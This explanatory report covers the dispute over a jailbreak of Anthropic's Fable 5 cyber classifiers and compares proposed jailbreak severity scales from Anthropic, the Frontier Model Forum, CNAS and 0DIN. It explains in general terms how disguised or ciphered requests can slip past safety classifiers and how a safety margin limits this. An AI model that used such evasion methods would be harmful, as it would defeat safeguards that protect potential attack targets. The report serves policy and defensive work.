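The government tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include that claim. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, although it later published one of Kimi K3 with AISI.

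Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the particular results in Amazon's report gave an attacker little or no uplift, but not what else the technique could have got from Fable 5 if someone had tried it on harder targets. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts or how much guidance the weaker models needed. An attacker would still gain something if Fable 5 found the same flaws faster or more reliably.

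The Center for AI Safety makes a different objection, arguing that government intervention would be understandable if people could easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 would then carry much the same danger as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic itself had decided was too dangerous to release to the public.

The evidence on how easily people could jailbreak Fable 5 is mixed. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Yet Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model, so it evidently did not count AISI's as one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also found no universal jailbreak in its July tests, but Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

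### How the safety margin works

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached only into the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and all harmful requests score at least 70. If the developer blocks everything from 70 up, a disguise that lowers scores by ten points lets through harmful requests that would have scored 70 to 79. If the developer blocks everything from 40 up, the same disguise lets through only harmless requests that would have scored 40 to 49. An attacker would have to lower the scores by more than 30 points to get any harmful request past the classifier.

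The margin works only against disguises that lower the score slightly. A cipher that the classifier can't decode might lower the score from 90 to 5, and no practical margin would cover that drop.

The extra protection also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 69. Users see a notice that Fable 5 has blocked their request, and Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block. The list includes all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and all high-risk uses that attackers and defenders share, such as developing exploits. Most of the safety margin comes from also blocking many lower-risk uses, such as scanning public systems. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and repairs but sometimes block them by mistake.

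Finding software flaws is hard to place on this list. Anthropic treats it as high risk if other widely available models couldn't find the flaw, and low risk if they could. But when a user submits code for checking, the classifier can't determine in advance how hard its flaws will be to find. So Anthropic must choose between blocking a lot of useful defensive work and letting through some requests that reveal flaws that are very hard to find.

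The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report also fits poorly with Anthropic's account, because Anthropic's own list classes exploit development as high risk. Anthropic described the work as routine and defensive, and security teams do write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. But given the high-risk classification, Anthropic's case for calling the jailbreak minor depends mainly on the lack of uplift, not on the kind of request that got through.

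The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a variation might get through more often. Even the original technique could occasionally succeed if someone kept trying. Anthropic says what gets through in these rare cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the remaining failures matter little, but outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's claim from the block rate.

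The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Resilient Cyber's article reports that its writer triggered the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and was switched to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, the update inconveniences users to block something that was never dangerous, so its main benefit may have been ending the suspension.

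### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed the need for a common scale of jailbreak severity. There was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to act. A theoretical result also supports rating jailbreaks instead of hoping to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The risk depends on how hard the successful prompts are to find, which the proof doesn't address.

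The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic and its partners drafted, has four axes:

- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. The top score, 4, is for answers at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or ones that greatly speed up an expert's work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack or target the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
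- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, scores 0.

Unreliable answers lower the score for capability gain. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify them.

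The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, raters can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

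Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, as on a logarithmic scale. Adding the scores is therefore consistent with the formula for λ, which multiplies its factors, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. If every extra point on any axis tripled the expected harm, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 27 times as serious. Capability gain needs a special rule because a jailbreak with no uplift should add no harm, but in a simple sum it could still earn many points for being broad, easy to use and public.

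The special rule would have decided the Fable 5 case. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work just as well, the jailbreak rates CJS-0. If Fable 5 made the work much faster or easier, the capability gain might be above zero, and the other three scores would count. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether weaker models could do the work as well as Fable 5, which the government could have tested by running them on it.

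### Why severity can fall without a fix

Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, shows how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools can find at the time. If an attacker had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, they would have gained a great deal. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

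A rating can therefore fall even if the developer has fixed nothing. This makes sense for measuring how much harm one model adds, but a lower rating doesn't mean the world is safer. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model would be rated less severe even though the total danger had risen.

A rating can also become too low if the same technique works on the developer's next model, and that model is more capable than the old one and anything else available. A jailbreak previously rated CJS-1 would then need a new assessment. The rule against lowering a score applies only within a single assessment, so a later assessment can give a higher or lower rating.

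### The Forum's rating framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's scale. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

The framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each axis as follows:

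| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable at cyberattacks as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer the model throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
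| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that scores zero may still need a response, but ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to deal with it.

Anthropic's scale gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that provides help that would matter to an expert, while the Forum's gives it to one that recovers nearly everything the model could do without safeguards. A jailbreak with a large jailbreak tax might therefore fall short of the Forum's top score even if the remaining capability was very useful to an expert. The Forum's scale could also give a high score to a complete bypass of a model that is only slightly better than existing tools.

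A technique can also score 3 for scope without being a universal jailbreak. It could get that score by working reliably on two unrelated kinds of attack, even if it failed on every other kind and so did not meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold.

Kumari reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and set a comment deadline of 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on the ratings until then.

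### Scoring one jailbreak on both scales

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model used earlier, is now public and better at cyberattacks than any other available model. Two researchers spend three months and a large computing budget finding a jailbreak. With the jailbreak, Heron can find hard-to-detect software flaws and, as a separate task, write malware, almost as well as it could without safeguards. Someone who knows the technique can reuse it after a little practice. The researchers report it to the developer in confidence, but somebody later posts it on a public forum. A year after that, open-weight models can do everything Heron can.

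The following scores are one reasonable reading of the published descriptions:

| Stage | Forum: gain, scope, deployment, discovery | Forum total out of 12 | Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 8 | High on three axes, 0 for discoverability |
| Posted on a forum | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 11 | High on all four, probably CJS-4 |
| Open-weight models match Heron | 0, 3, 2, 3 | 8 | CJS-0 |

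The confidential jailbreak and the obsolete one both total 8 on the Forum's axes, but only the confidential one gives an attacker anything new. The Forum's limit based on capability gain should therefore give them very different final ratings, as Anthropic's special rule does.

The confidential rating also assumes that nobody else has the technique. If a well-funded group had found it independently and was saving it for later, the discovery score would still be zero, even though one of the most dangerous attackers already had it. Both scales can rate only jailbreaks that someone has reported or noticed, and as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, many researchers have no safe way to report them.

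### Adoption and other kinds of harm

Neither scale has an axis for the number of users. The Heron jailbreak would get the same scores whether the model had a million users or a billion. If the same share of users tried the published technique, the expected number of successful jailbreaks, λ, would be a thousand times higher with a billion users.

One reasonable argument for leaving adoption out is that a determined attacker can open an account on any public model, however few people use it. The number of users matters more for people who would try a published jailbreak on a chatbot they already have but wouldn't look for another. It also matters for models that only vetted people can query. The Forum's framework partly covers this last case, since a technique scores 0 for discovery if finding it requires privileged access.

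Two other proposals come closer to measuring reach. CNAS suggests rating jailbreaks on universality, depth, the danger of what they unlock, and diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long agentic task. Neither industry scale measures depth separately, though it can matter greatly to an attacker who wants a model to work through many steps.

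0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. Its formula is

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of harmful subjects the technique works on, and F is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one company and one model, the score would fall to 5.05.

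Unlike the industry scales, the formula accounts for whether a jailbreak works on several companies' models, which makes it harder to contain. But it gives ChatGPT no more weight than a small competitor, and it has no term for uplift, so it would give the same score to a jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell in 2021, before it was public, and one that helped someone find it today.

Both industry scales also cover only cyberattacks, and extending them to biological weapons would take more than new examples. Log4Shell's rating falls partly because the tools that help attackers find the flaw also help defenders find and repair it. Nobody can repair people's vulnerability to a disease in the same way. If several models could already help someone make a biological weapon, jailbreaking one more might give little extra help, but the danger would remain. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem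 by comparing a model's help in biology with that of the tools available in 2021, although this could overstate how much a new model adds.

### Objections and replies

Resilient Cyber bases its criticism on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's scale. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that covers more of the circumstances.

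A jailbreak scale could repeat this mistake. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot, but it would receive the same rating in both cases if it unlocked the same cyber skills. A developer can't know the details of every customer's system, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most didn't adjust CVSS scores for their own systems.

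Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but argues that a rough common measure is still useful. Raters can raise a score when the four axes understate the danger, and Anthropic's plans for responding to jailbreaks do consider whether attackers are already using them. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic would begin deploying fixes for such a jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. These answers are reasonable for emergencies, but they leave a lot to the rater's judgement in less obvious cases.

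The rater's independence therefore matters. Resilient Cyber argues that companies shouldn't control the scale used to judge their own models, and would prefer to merge the work with a project at OWASP, a nonprofit that sets standards for software security. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest in the outcome. The other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also people from government agencies, a bank and a university. The Forum's framework has moved the work from one company to an industry body, which makes a shared standard more likely but leaves the companies in charge.

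CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies, rate its severity and share the result across the government. Under this process, the agencies would have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before anyone decided whether to withdraw Fable 5. Testing takes time, though, and officials might still want to restrict a model while they waited. CNAS's list of possible responses includes limiting access to people with verified identities, which would be less disruptive than a complete shutdown.

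Agreeing on a severity rating would not settle when a government should intervene. Anthropic plans to match its own response to a jailbreak's severity, and CNAS wants the government to do the same, but neither specifies a level at which a model should go offline. Officials and a developer could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to suspend a model with hundreds of millions of users.
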